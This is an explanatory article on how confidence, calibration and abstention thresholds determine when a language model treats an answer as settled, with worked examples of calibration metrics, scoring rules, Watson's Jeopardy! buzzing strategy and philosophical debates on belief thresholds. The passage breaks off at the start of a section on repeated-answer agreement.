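# How confidence and calibration determine when an AI system treats an answer as settled

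## What does it mean for an AI system to treat an answer as settled?

An AI system can treat an answer as settled by stating it without reservation, no longer checking it, acting on it, or keeping it when someone objects. Because people, and increasingly other software, rely on an AI system's answers without checking them, it matters when the system treats an answer as settled and whether it is calibrated. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it holds with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is an old idea in statistics and weather forecasting.

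*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) includes a multiple-choice question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010. The question was adapted from a collection of hard factual questions, and the correct answer among its four options is Michio Sugeno. Such questions are difficult for a model. Accuracy on the set was 40.5%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Suppose a chatbot is asked the question without the four options and replies "Hiroshi Inose", which is wrong.

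An AI system may state an answer flatly, without an "I think" or "possibly". *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on 142 factual questions, and two raters marked the replies for hedging. The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, and most of their correct answers too. Hedges still carried some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used words like "definitely". Every prompt included an instruction to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have removed hedges that a chatbot would otherwise produce.

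In a harsher test in the same experiment, the researchers asked each question again with its main referent removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of these prompts and answered the rest, getting 52.0% of those answers wrong. In only 5.7% of the answers, they stated who they had assumed the question was about or noted that something was missing. More knowledge would not have helped much, because the question left out information needed to answer it.

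A right answer is still better stated without hedging. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces a developer's behaviour specification that ranks responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, hedging helps only when the answer is wrong, so a system should not hedge everything.

The chatbot may also settle the matter by not looking any further. With a search tool it could have looked the award up, and without one it could at least have compared a few candidates before replying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark, sits up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered at once gave "sugar cube" and then explained, line by line, why it fits. A reasoning system, which writes out intermediate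 steps before its reply, began with a candidate no better than a sugar cube but kept looking. It considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and ended on the coffee bean.

Acting on the answer is more serious. An AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to pursue a goal with little supervision, could put Inose's name in a press release and send it out. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their probability of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Those cases are striking, but overconfidence appeared in all of the results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that when several components work in a chain, the system uses confidence to decide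 whether to act, ask the user or stop, and one component's overconfident error passes straight into the next step.

Finally, someone may object: "Are you sure? I thought it was Sugeno." Kumaran and colleagues studied such objections with two-option questions about the latitude of cities. After the model chose, they gave it advice from an invented second model with a stated accuracy and let it choose again. They left its first answer visible in some cases and hid it in others. When the advice contradicted that answer, the model switched in 39.2% of cases with the answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden. The question and the advice were the same in both conditions, so seeing its own answer made the model more likely to keep it.

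These behaviours do not always go together. The answer format in that experiment ("My answer is: b") left no room for hedging, yet when the answer was hidden, most answers still changed after the first contradiction. A chatbot can also hedge a name in its reply and then use it in a document as if it were certain. That an answer is settled in one respect is therefore weak evidence that it is settled in the others.

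### What a language model puts out

A language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. In pretraining, developers use an algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to improve its predictions on billions or trillions of examples of text and other data. This produces a base model. In post-training, they refine the base model for use, partly by training it on selected examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from people's preferences or, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a *model*, such as GPT-5, from the *system* that developers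 build around it, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and other parts.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the question and the tokens before it:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

If "Michio" had a probability of 0.50 as the first token and "Sugeno" had 0.98 after it, the full name would have a probability of 0.49. This is the probability that the model produces those words, not the probability that Sugeno won the award. The model may also give some probability to "Professor Sugeno" or "It was Michio Sugeno", which express the same answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that such probabilities concern tokens and not the correctness of the answer. Researchers have several ways to estimate the probability that an answer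 is correct from token probabilities, or to ask the model for a number directly.

The mechanism also helps explain the flat tone. The user sees the same word whether the leading token has a probability of 0.35 or 0.99, so the text doesn't show the uncertainty at that step unless the model also generates a hedge.

### Confidence, calibration and threshold

Confidence is the system's estimate, stated or internal, of the probability that a single answer is right. Finlay and colleagues separate the confidence a model gives before reasoning from the confidence it gives afterwards. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it would solve the question over many attempts. Afterwards, it estimates the probability that the particular answer it reached, through a particular chain of steps, is right. The two estimates can differ without either being a mistake.

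Calibration belongs to a collection of answers, and nobody can tell from the Inose reply alone whether the chatbot is well calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition, which is that for every value p between 0 and 1

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes at a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Calibration is different from accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier of a 1998 design with a much deeper modern one, and found that the modern network was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. A model that is right only 30% of the time can still be perfectly calibrated if it assigns 30% confidence to every answer.

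The threshold is the level of confidence that the system requires before it answers, stops checking or acts. Someone may set it explicitly, or training may produce it without anyone choosing it, and where it should be set depends on how serious a mistake would be. For the same reason, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) separates learning a score that tells right answers from wrong ones, calibrating that score, and applying a threshold to it.

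People easily confuse confidence, threshold and calibration because the visible behaviour can be the same. Suppose two chatbots both assign 85% confidence to the answer "Inose". The one with a threshold of 80% prints the name and stops, while the one with a threshold of 95% runs a search first. A third chatbot also has a threshold of 95%, but it assigns 97% confidence to answers of this kind and gets only 70% of them right. It prints the name as readily as the first, but correcting its confidence estimates would help more than raising its threshold a little. Confidence and threshold together determine whether a system settles an answer, and calibration affects how often its settled answers are right.

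### The measures, on one hundred answers

Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Overall it is right 69 times.

The 60% group is exactly as good as its label. The 90% group is right only 75% of the time. A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against confidence, with perfect calibration along the diagonal, so the first group is a point on the line and the second a point 15 percentage points below it, which is overconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many answers lie behind each point. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) takes that into account by averaging the gaps, each weighted by the size of its group:

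ECE = 0.60 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.40 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09

Real confidence figures seldom fall on just two values, so researchers first sort them into bins, and the choice of bins affects the result. If the 60% group had been right 33 times out of 40, the system would be underconfident in that group and overconfident in the other, with an ECE of 0.18. If all 100 answers were put in a single bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 78%, giving an ECE of zero. Researchers can avoid choosing bins by smoothing the data instead, as in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026).

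The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the average squared difference between the confidence stated for each answer and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

Brier = (45 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9² + 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.222

More than half of that total comes from the 15 wrong answers at 90%, because squaring makes a confident mistake expensive.

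Neither number isolates *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the labels. Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The example has 69 × 31 = 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 of them, the wrong answer does in 360, and 1,059 are ties.

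AUROC = (720 + 1,059 / 2) / 2,139 ≈ 0.58

A value of 1 would mean the system perfectly separates its good answers from its bad ones, and 0.5 is chance, so this system does only slightly better than chance.

If the system gave the same answers but attached 69% confidence to every one, its confidence would equal its accuracy and the ECE would be zero. The Brier score would also improve, to 0.214. But all the pairs would be tied, so AUROC would drop to 0.5 and the confidence figures would no longer help identify which answers to doubt. With a threshold of 65%, the system would settle all 100 answers, 31 of them wrong. With a threshold of 70%, it would settle none. Finlay and colleagues, like Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, warn that a model can look well calibrated on ECE in this way, by predicting its average accuracy for every answer.

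A better repair is to keep the two groups separate and relabel the 90% group as 75%. The ECE again falls to zero, and the Brier score falls to 0.2085, the best of the three. AUROC does not change, because relabelling keeps the answers in the same order. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) states the general rule that AUROC depends only on the ordering of confidences, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged.

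| Confidence figures | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 69% on all 100 | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 75% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.58 |

The constant has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score than the original system, although it carries less information. Any system that is right 69% of the time starts from 0.2139, which is the constant's score. The original system's slight sorting of its answers lowers its score by 0.0054, but overstating the better group's accuracy raises it by 0.0135. Relabelling removes that increase and keeps the reduction from sorting. Terven and colleagues caution that a lower Brier score does not by itself show better calibration, since the gain may have come from better sorting.

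Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it doesn't measure whether confidence scores match accuracy. They are right that an 80% threshold is no use if answers given 90% confidence are correct only 75% of the time. But the example also gives a reason to worry more about discrimination. Anyone with a record of past answers and their outcomes could have corrected the 90% to 75%, at least for questions of the same kind. Relabelling the constant 69% cannot show which 31 answers are wrong, because that takes new information about the individual answers.

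The hedges that Sadi and colleagues counted have an AUROC of 0.56, about as weak a signal as the confidence figures in the example. Developers of most widely used models do not publish the corresponding numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey, and note that OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did cover calibration. Most of these benchmarks already mark each answer right or wrong, so developers would only need to record a confidence score with each one.

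## How high should confidence be before an answer counts as settled?

How sure a system needs to be depends on how bad a wrong answer would be and how valuable a right one would be. In a test, the examiner can set both through the scoring. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose that the instructions in language model tests state a threshold t, which they call a *confidence target*. The model should answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

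The penalty looks odd, but it makes t the break-even point. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Since 1 − t is positive, the expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. Below that, the system does better by abstaining.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
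|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −19 |

At t = 0.9, a system needs nine right answers to make up for one wrong one. (Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds.) Ordinary marking has no penalty for wrong answers, which corresponds to t = 0, so any guess is better than no answer. The SAT, an admission test for American colleges, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong choice among five options. That corresponds to t = 0.2, the accuracy of a random guess, so a student gained nothing on average by guessing at random and a little by guessing after ruling out one option.

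Ideally, the penalty would match the harm a mistake causes in real use. Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm varies with the question, the application and the user. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary or even random threshold, as long as the model is told what it is. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model beats a bold one only when the penalty happens to be high. Stating the penalty lets one model adjust and do best at every threshold. Developers can also use the same rule as a reward in training.

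Outside a test, silence is seldom worth exactly zero. Let a right answer be worth R, let a wrong one cost W, and let not answering be worth S. Answering pays when pR − (1 − p)W is greater than S, which means

p > (S + W)/(R + W).

If a right answer is worth R = 1 and a wrong one does harm W = 1, the threshold depends on S, the value of the alternative to answering. If the alternative is declining to answer, and that is worth nothing, the threshold is 0.5. If the alternative is a web search that will find the right answer after a short delay, S might be 0.9, and the threshold rises to 0.95. A chatbot with a search tool should therefore need more confidence before it prints "Hiroshi Inose" than the same chatbot without one, even though a wrong name does the same damage. A system can use the same comparison to decide when to stop searching. If not answering does harm, S is negative and the threshold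 falls.

A confidence threshold covers only some of the cases in which a system should abstain. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of work on abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method as estimating a model's confidence and abstaining when it falls below a threshold. They add that a system should also abstain when a question is incomplete, when no one could know the answer, or when answering would be unsafe, and that confidence captures these cases poorly. The earlier question about the tribe of an unnamed chief is one such case.

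### Chow's rule and the price of caution

Confidence thresholds are older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), by the engineer C. K. Chow, covers machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, and may reject an input instead of labelling it. It gives an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. In the simplest case, a right label carries no penalty, a wrong one carries a penalty of 1, and a rejection carries a smaller penalty, c. The machine should then label the input only when the probability of error is below c, so the confidence threshold is 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection penalty of 0.2, which means answering only when the probability of being right is above 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and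 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision.

Terven and colleagues restate the same rule by giving 1 − t points for a right answer and taking away t for a wrong one, so the expected score is p − t. This is Kalai and colleagues' score multiplied by 1 − t, and also Chow's cost with the sign reversed and c added. For a single threshold, all three versions lead to the same decision. They differ when someone averages results over several thresholds, because an error at t = 0.99 loses 99 points in Kalai and colleagues' version and 0.99 in Terven and colleagues'.

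A hospital may find it hard to compare the harm of a wrong diagnosis with the loss of an hour of a doctor's time, and may prefer to require that at most 5% of the system's released answers be wrong. This is a limit on *selective risk*, the share of the system's answers that are wrong. *Coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three ways of setting the goal: assign losses to errors and abstentions and minimise the expected loss, fix the highest acceptable selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise selective risk. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to answer when the probability of error is below a cut-off, abstain when it is above, and answer some fraction of the cases that fall exactly on it.

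Suppose someone has corrected the labels on the 100 answers from the earlier example, so that the system gives 60 answers at 75% and 40 at 60%, and both figures are accurate. If the system releases only the 75% group, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 25%. If it releases everything, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 31%. Now suppose the user accepts a selective risk of up to 28%. The system can release all 60 answers from the 75% group and a random 15 of the other 40. On average, that makes 15 + 6 = 21 errors among 75 answers, or 28%.

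A limit on selective risk applies to the average across released answers, so more certain answers can offset less certain ones. It would have been a mistake to turn "at most 28% wrong" into "answer only above 72% confidence", because a threshold applies even to the least certain released answer. That rule would have released 60 answers instead of 75.

A graph of selective risk against coverage shows every policy of this kind that a given set of confidence figures allows. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called this the *risk-coverage trade-off*. In the example, the curve stays flat at 25% up to a coverage of 60% and then climbs to 31%. A system that gave every answer the same confidence could only choose at random which ones to release, so its curve would be flat at 31%. A perfect ordering would put all 69 right answers first, so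 the risk would stay at zero until coverage passed 69%. Averaged over all coverage levels, the selective risk is about 26% for the example, 31% for constant confidence and 5% for the perfect ordering. The example system is much closer to constant confidence, which is consistent with its AUROC of 0.58.

The curve also shows how many right answers are lost by withholding more. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* shows, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates, that if errors are plotted against rejections, the slope of the curve at any point equals the rejection threshold there. In the example, withholding the 40 weaker answers avoids 16 errors, or 0.4 per answer withheld, but gives up 24 right answers. Withholding the other 60 as well avoids only 15 more errors, or 0.25 per answer, and gives up another 45 right answers. Each further cut in the error rate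 therefore means giving up more right answers than the one before.

### When the confidence figures are wrong

All of this assumes that when a system is 80% confident, it is right 80% of the time. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed the true probabilities were known, which they usually aren't in real problems.

The original labels put 90% on 60 answers, but only 45 of them are right. With t = 0.8, an error loses 4 points, and the system releases these 60 answers and withholds the rest. In effect, its threshold is 75% or lower instead of the 80% the user asked for. If the labels were accurate, the system would score 30 points. Instead it gains 45 for its right answers and loses 15 × 4 = 60 for its wrong ones, a total of −15. Saying "I don't know" a hundred times would have scored zero.

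The same overconfidence would have done no harm at t = 0.7. The penalty there is 7/3, so the released answers earn 45 − 35 = 10 points, and correct labels would have led to the same decisions. A wrong confidence figure changes a decision only if the threshold lies between that figure and the true accuracy, here between 75% and 90%. The damage from miscalibration therefore depends on where the user sets the threshold, which is one reason an average such as the expected calibration error is a poor guide to it.

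Underconfidence also does harm, but the harm is harder to see because the system never gives the answers. If 33 of the 40 answers labelled 60% had been right, the system would still have withheld them all at t = 0.8, though giving them would have earned 33 − 28 = 5 points.

If the errors in stated confidence differ from one kind of question to another, no single threshold can correct them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For a chatbot, that could mean requiring a stated 95% on medical questions and 85% on geography because its medical answers at 95% have been right no more often than its geography answers at 85%. Other methods use past data to set a threshold that guarantees an error rate, as long as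 the new questions resemble the old ones.

Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to judge a language model's answers to trivia questions and calibrated its scores on questions of the same kind. They then used it without changes on NQ-Open, a collection of questions from Google searches. With thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the system scored lower on NQ-Open than it would have by never answering.

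### Watson's moving threshold

Watson, a question-answering system built by IBM, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television in February 2011. Players may choose not to answer, so Watson had to judge when to answer as well as be accurate. Slides by IBM Research (2010) track the system's progress from 2007 on a graph of precision (the share of answers that were right) against the percentage of questions answered, which is the risk-coverage curve turned upside down.

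In *Jeopardy!*, the first of three players to buzz after the host reads a clue may respond. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and lets the other players try. Because the gain and loss are equal, a player who wants the highest expected score should buzz when more than 50% confident. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) reports that Watson's confidence threshold for buzzing was close to 50% in the vast majority of game situations.

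Many of the former contestants who played practice games against Watson thought this was too low, and some objected loudly. At 50% confidence Watson gains nothing on average, and if it is wrong an opponent may benefit. The IBM team replied that staying silent also hurts a player, because it leaves the clue to the opponents. They estimated these effects for a simulated human player facing a $1,000 clue early in the game. A right answer raised the player's chance of winning by 3.25 percentage points, and staying silent lowered it by 0.86. They assumed that a wrong answer would lower it by 3.25 points plus the same 0.86, or 4.11 in all. In the formula given earlier, R is 3.25, W is 4.11 and S is −0.86, which gives a threshold of 3.25/7.36, or 44%.

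They nevertheless left Watson's confidence threshold at about 50%, and in hindsight they thought this may have been prudent. Watson was slightly overconfident in that range, and many of its wrong answers there revealed the right one to its opponents.

In the same analysis, the threshold rises to 67% or 68% after one wrong answer from another player and to 78% after two wrong answers. The penalty for an error hardly changes, but strong players tend to miss the same clues, so an opponent's mistake is evidence that the clue is harder than it looked. The 67% applies to the player's confidence before hearing that mistake. When the team assumed that players' errors were unrelated, the thresholds stayed between 49% and 53%. Most of the increase therefore reflects a loss of confidence, although it appears as a stricter threshold.

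Near the end of a game, the stakes did determine how confident Watson should be before buzzing. In the final round each player can bet up to their whole score on one last clue, so a leader with more than twice the runner-up's score can be sure of winning. The team simulated the clue just before that round, worth $2,000, with the human players at $13,000 and $6,600, and varied Watson's score. Watson should buzz at 12% confidence with just under $13,000, when a right answer would put it in the lead, but wait for 65% with just over $13,000, when a mistake would lose the lead. At $23,000 it should not buzz at all, since even a right answer would leave it with less than double the runner-up's score.

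In one practice game, the best confidence threshold for buzzing fell to zero. Watson had $28,000, its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800, and the last clue before the final round was worth $800. A right answer would secure the win, while a wrong one would leave Watson with $27,200, still more than twice $13,500, so the runner-up would have to answer the clue correctly to keep a chance of winning. The same was true if Watson didn't buzz, so it could lose nothing by guessing. These extreme cases all come from practice games and simulations. By the last five clues of the televised match, Watson had already secured the win, so it no longer mattered whether it buzzed.

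### Is a threshold enough for belief?

Whether a contestant buzzes doesn't show whether she believes her answer, since she might buzz at 12% confidence, which is too low for belief, or stay silent at 60%, which may be enough. Philosophers have long asked whether some level of confidence is enough for belief in any situation. Richard Foley, who defended the idea in *Working Without a Net* (1993), called it the *Lockean thesis*, after John Locke's remarks on degrees of assent. It holds that believing a claim rationally means having rational confidence in it above some threshold, which lies between one half and certainty and may be vague.

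Kenny Easwaran, in *Dr. Truthlove* (2016), derives such a threshold the way Kalai and colleagues do. Suppose that believing a truth adds value R and believing a falsehood subtracts W. Someone who wants the best expected balance of true over false beliefs should believe any claim with a probability above W/(R + W). If R is 1 and W is 4, the threshold is 80%. R and W reflect only the value of being right or wrong, not practical stakes such as money or danger.

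Henry Kyburg's *lottery paradox*, from *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961), is a problem for any threshold below 100%. Take a threshold of 99% and a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. The probability that ticket 1 loses is 99.9%, so a Lockean believes that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. If a person who believes two claims should also believe that both are true, the Lockean ends up believing that every ticket will lose, while knowing that one will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because for any threshold t below 100%, the same problem arises in a fair lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets.

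The *preface paradox*, which does not involve a lottery, comes from D. C. Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965). It describes an author who has checked every statement in a book and believes each one. The author also knows that earlier books contained mistakes, and so writes in the preface that this one surely does too. This admission is modest and sensible, but the author's beliefs cannot all be true.

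Suppose a chatbot writes a biography containing 50 independent claims, each 98% likely to be right. The probability that all of them are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. With a threshold of 95%, the chatbot may treat each claim as settled on its own. It may also treat any two as settled together, since both are right with a probability of 96%, but for three the probability falls to 94%. If the biography had 149 such claims, the probability of at least one error would pass 95%, so a Lockean would believe every claim in the text and also believe that the text contains an error. For a 50-claim biography to have a 90% chance of containing no errors, each claim would need to be about 99.8% likely to be right.

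Real claims are rarely independent. If the chatbot has confused two people with the same name, many of its statements will be wrong together. If all 50 claims were either all true or all false, the biography would be as reliable as a single claim.

The score also depends on what counts as one answer, so someone has to decide that before applying a threshold. Kalai and colleagues count a biography with one or more falsehoods as an error, though they note that it would be natural to consider how many it contains. At t = 0.75, the 50 claims have an expected total of 46 points when scored one at a time. Scored as a single answer worth 1 point, the same text has an expected score of about −1.5, so the chatbot should have declined to write it.

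Kyburg responded by giving up the principle that beliefs can always be joined together. On his view, it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that all of them will. David Christensen's *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) takes a similar line on the preface paradox, arguing that logic constrains degrees of confidence rather than plain belief. A person can then no longer reason freely from a long list of beliefs. This limit is reasonable, because the risk of error in each belief adds up, and a conclusion that follows from 50 of them may be improbable.

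Other philosophers keep the joining principle and deny that high probability is enough for belief. They can point out that someone who reads a football result in a reliable newspaper believes it and would normally say they know it, although newspapers do misprint scores. Someone holding a lottery ticket would not say, before the draw, that they know it will lose, even though they may be less likely to be wrong than the newspaper reader. Martin Smith, in *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010), suggests that the difference is that an error in the newspaper would need explaining, while a winning ticket would not, because some ticket had to win. This fits the lottery well, but it is less clear how it helps someone who has written a long book, whose beliefs may each rest on the ordinary kind of evidence.

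Hannes Leitgeb, in *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014), requires a belief to have a high probability that stays high when the believer learns anything compatible with the belief. In a fair 1,000-ticket lottery, "Ticket 1 will lose" fails this test, because learning that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2 lowers a ticket holder's confidence from 99.9% to 50%. Beliefs that pass can safely be combined. But the result depends on how the believer divides up the possibilities. If the only options under consideration are that ticket 1 wins and that it doesn't, the believer can't learn that the winner is ticket 1 or ticket 2, so the belief passes. Critics find it strange that what someone may believe should depend on how they divide up the possibilities.

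Requiring certainty would also avoid both paradoxes, but it would rule out almost every belief. By that standard, a calibrated language model would hardly ever treat an answer as settled.

The paradoxes do not affect the scoring rule, which determines whether a system should release an answer and does not require the released answers to be consistent as a set. They matter when a system stores its answers and treats them as fixed premises for later work. If an agent stops tracking its 98% confidence in a claim once the claim passes the threshold, it can combine 50 such claims into a plan that will probably fail, even though no single step looks doubtful.

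### Should the stakes count?

In *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002), Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath describe a traveller in Boston who is about to take a train to Providence. A stranger mentions that the train makes all the small stops, including Foxboro. If the traveller is only curious, it seems fine to say that he knows the train stops there. But if his career depends on being in Foxboro, it seems that he should check with someone else, even though he has heard the same remark.

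Under Chow's rule, whether the traveller should check also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose he is 95% confident and asking a conductor is 1 unit of trouble. If a mistake would cause 5 units of trouble, he should ask only when his confidence is below 80%, so he doesn't need to. If it would cause 200, he needs 99.5% confidence to skip asking, so he should ask. Everyone in the debate accepts this, but they disagree about whether the anxious traveller *knows* that the train stops in Foxboro.

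Fantl and McGrath argue that the traveller doesn't know the claim, because a person who knows something may act on it, and he cannot reasonably act on this. Jason Stanley reaches a similar view in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), where he considers a woman who remembers that her bank was open on a recent Saturday. If little depends on it, she knows that the bank will be open this Saturday, but if a large bill is about to fall due, she doesn't. On both accounts, how bad an error would be helps to determine what a person may take as known.

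The objection is that evidence alone should determine what a person believes, and the stakes should affect only what the person does about it. The two travellers have heard the same remark from the same stranger, and the train is equally likely to stop for both. If the stakes matter to knowledge, the anxious traveller could come to know that the train stops at Foxboro because his employer rang to cancel the meeting, even though the call is not evidence about the train. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold the general position in *Evidentialism* (1985) that whether a person is justified in believing something depends entirely on the person's evidence.

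Defenders of the stakes view answer that their opponents must accept remarks such as "I know it stops there, but I had better find out whether it does", which sound contradictory. The evidentialist can reply that the remark is awkward but true, since people do double-check things they know when a mistake would be disastrous. Keith DeRose, who devised the original bank cases in 1992, thinks instead that the standard for applying the word "know" is higher in some conversations than in others, so the relaxed speaker and the worried one can both be right.

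Experiments on how people use the word "know" have not settled whether the stakes affect its use. Ángel Pinillos (2012) asked people how many times a student would have to proofread an essay before he knew it had no typos, and they gave a higher number when more depended on the essay. Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer (2015) argued that the phrasing of the question produced the difference. A later study by David Rose and colleagues, run in many countries, found that the stakes had no effect on whether people said that someone knew.

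The evidentialists have the better case when a confidence figure is meant to be calibrated. Suppose a chatbot is 95% sure of a drug dose but reports 70% because a wrong dose would be dangerous. Over many such questions, its 70% answers would be right 95% of the time, so the figure would be miscalibrated. A nurse and a student revising for an exam may also ask the same question, and a figure adjusted for a guess about their stakes would suit at most one of them. The stakes should instead affect the threshold for treating the answer as settled, so the nurse can require 99.9% confidence and the student can accept much less.

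However, the decision to stop checking must depend on the stakes. 95% confidence in the dose is enough for the student to treat it as settled, but the nurse should look it up.

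## How is a language model's confidence measured and calibrated?

A chatbot's reply usually doesn't include a confidence figure, so a nurse who requires 99.9% confidence in a drug dose has nothing to compare with that threshold. Researchers can get a figure by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, having the model judge its own answer, asking it for a percentage, asking the same question several times and comparing the answers, or training a small classifier on the model's internal state. These methods can give very different figures for the same answer.

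### Where the figure comes from

Measuring confidence from token probabilities takes the least extra computation, because the model already computes them while writing the answer. Software usually adds their logarithms instead of multiplying the probabilities, which avoids very small numbers. For "Michio Sugeno", with token probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98, the logarithms are −0.693 and −0.020. Their sum is −0.713, which corresponds to the 0.49 calculated earlier. Long answers get low figures simply because they have more tokens, so researchers often divide the sum by the number of tokens. Here, that gives −0.357, or a confidence of 0.70, which is no longer the probability of any particular event.

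Some commercial services don't show users the token probabilities. Even when they do, an answer's probability is split among its different phrasings. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. Token probabilities are also less useful when a model reasons before answering. Once it has written several steps ending in "so the winner was Inose", it will almost certainly give "Inose" as its final answer, however poor the steps were. The probability of those last tokens will be close to 1 and show almost nothing about whether the answer is right.

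Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic avoided the problem of phrasing in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had a model propose an answer, then showed it the question and that answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability the model gave to "True" is called *P(True)*. "Michio Sugeno" and "Professor Sugeno" can both score highly on this measure because probability is no longer divided between them. Wen and colleagues describe a later variant that adds the word "True" after the response and measures the probability the model gives it.

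P(True) requires one more short run of the model. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models evaluated their own answers more accurately, and that showing a model several of its other attempts first also helped. The method's weakness is that the same model generates and evaluates the answer. If it has learned a false association between Inose and the award, that association can produce the wrong answer and then lead the model to rate it as likely to be true.

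Asking for confidence as a percentage works with any chatbot and adds only a few tokens. The usual failure is that nearly all the percentages are high. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, put 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google. It got 57.2% right but reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7%. The percentages had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance, while the spread of the model's probabilities for its first token had an AUROC of 0.701. The token probabilities therefore contained some information about likely errors that was missing from the percentages.

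Cacioli used a very short prompt and a small model, so the result may not apply to a large model with more careful instructions. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that the stated confidence of post-trained chatbots was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. The two results are compatible because good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination.

#### Agreement among repeated answers

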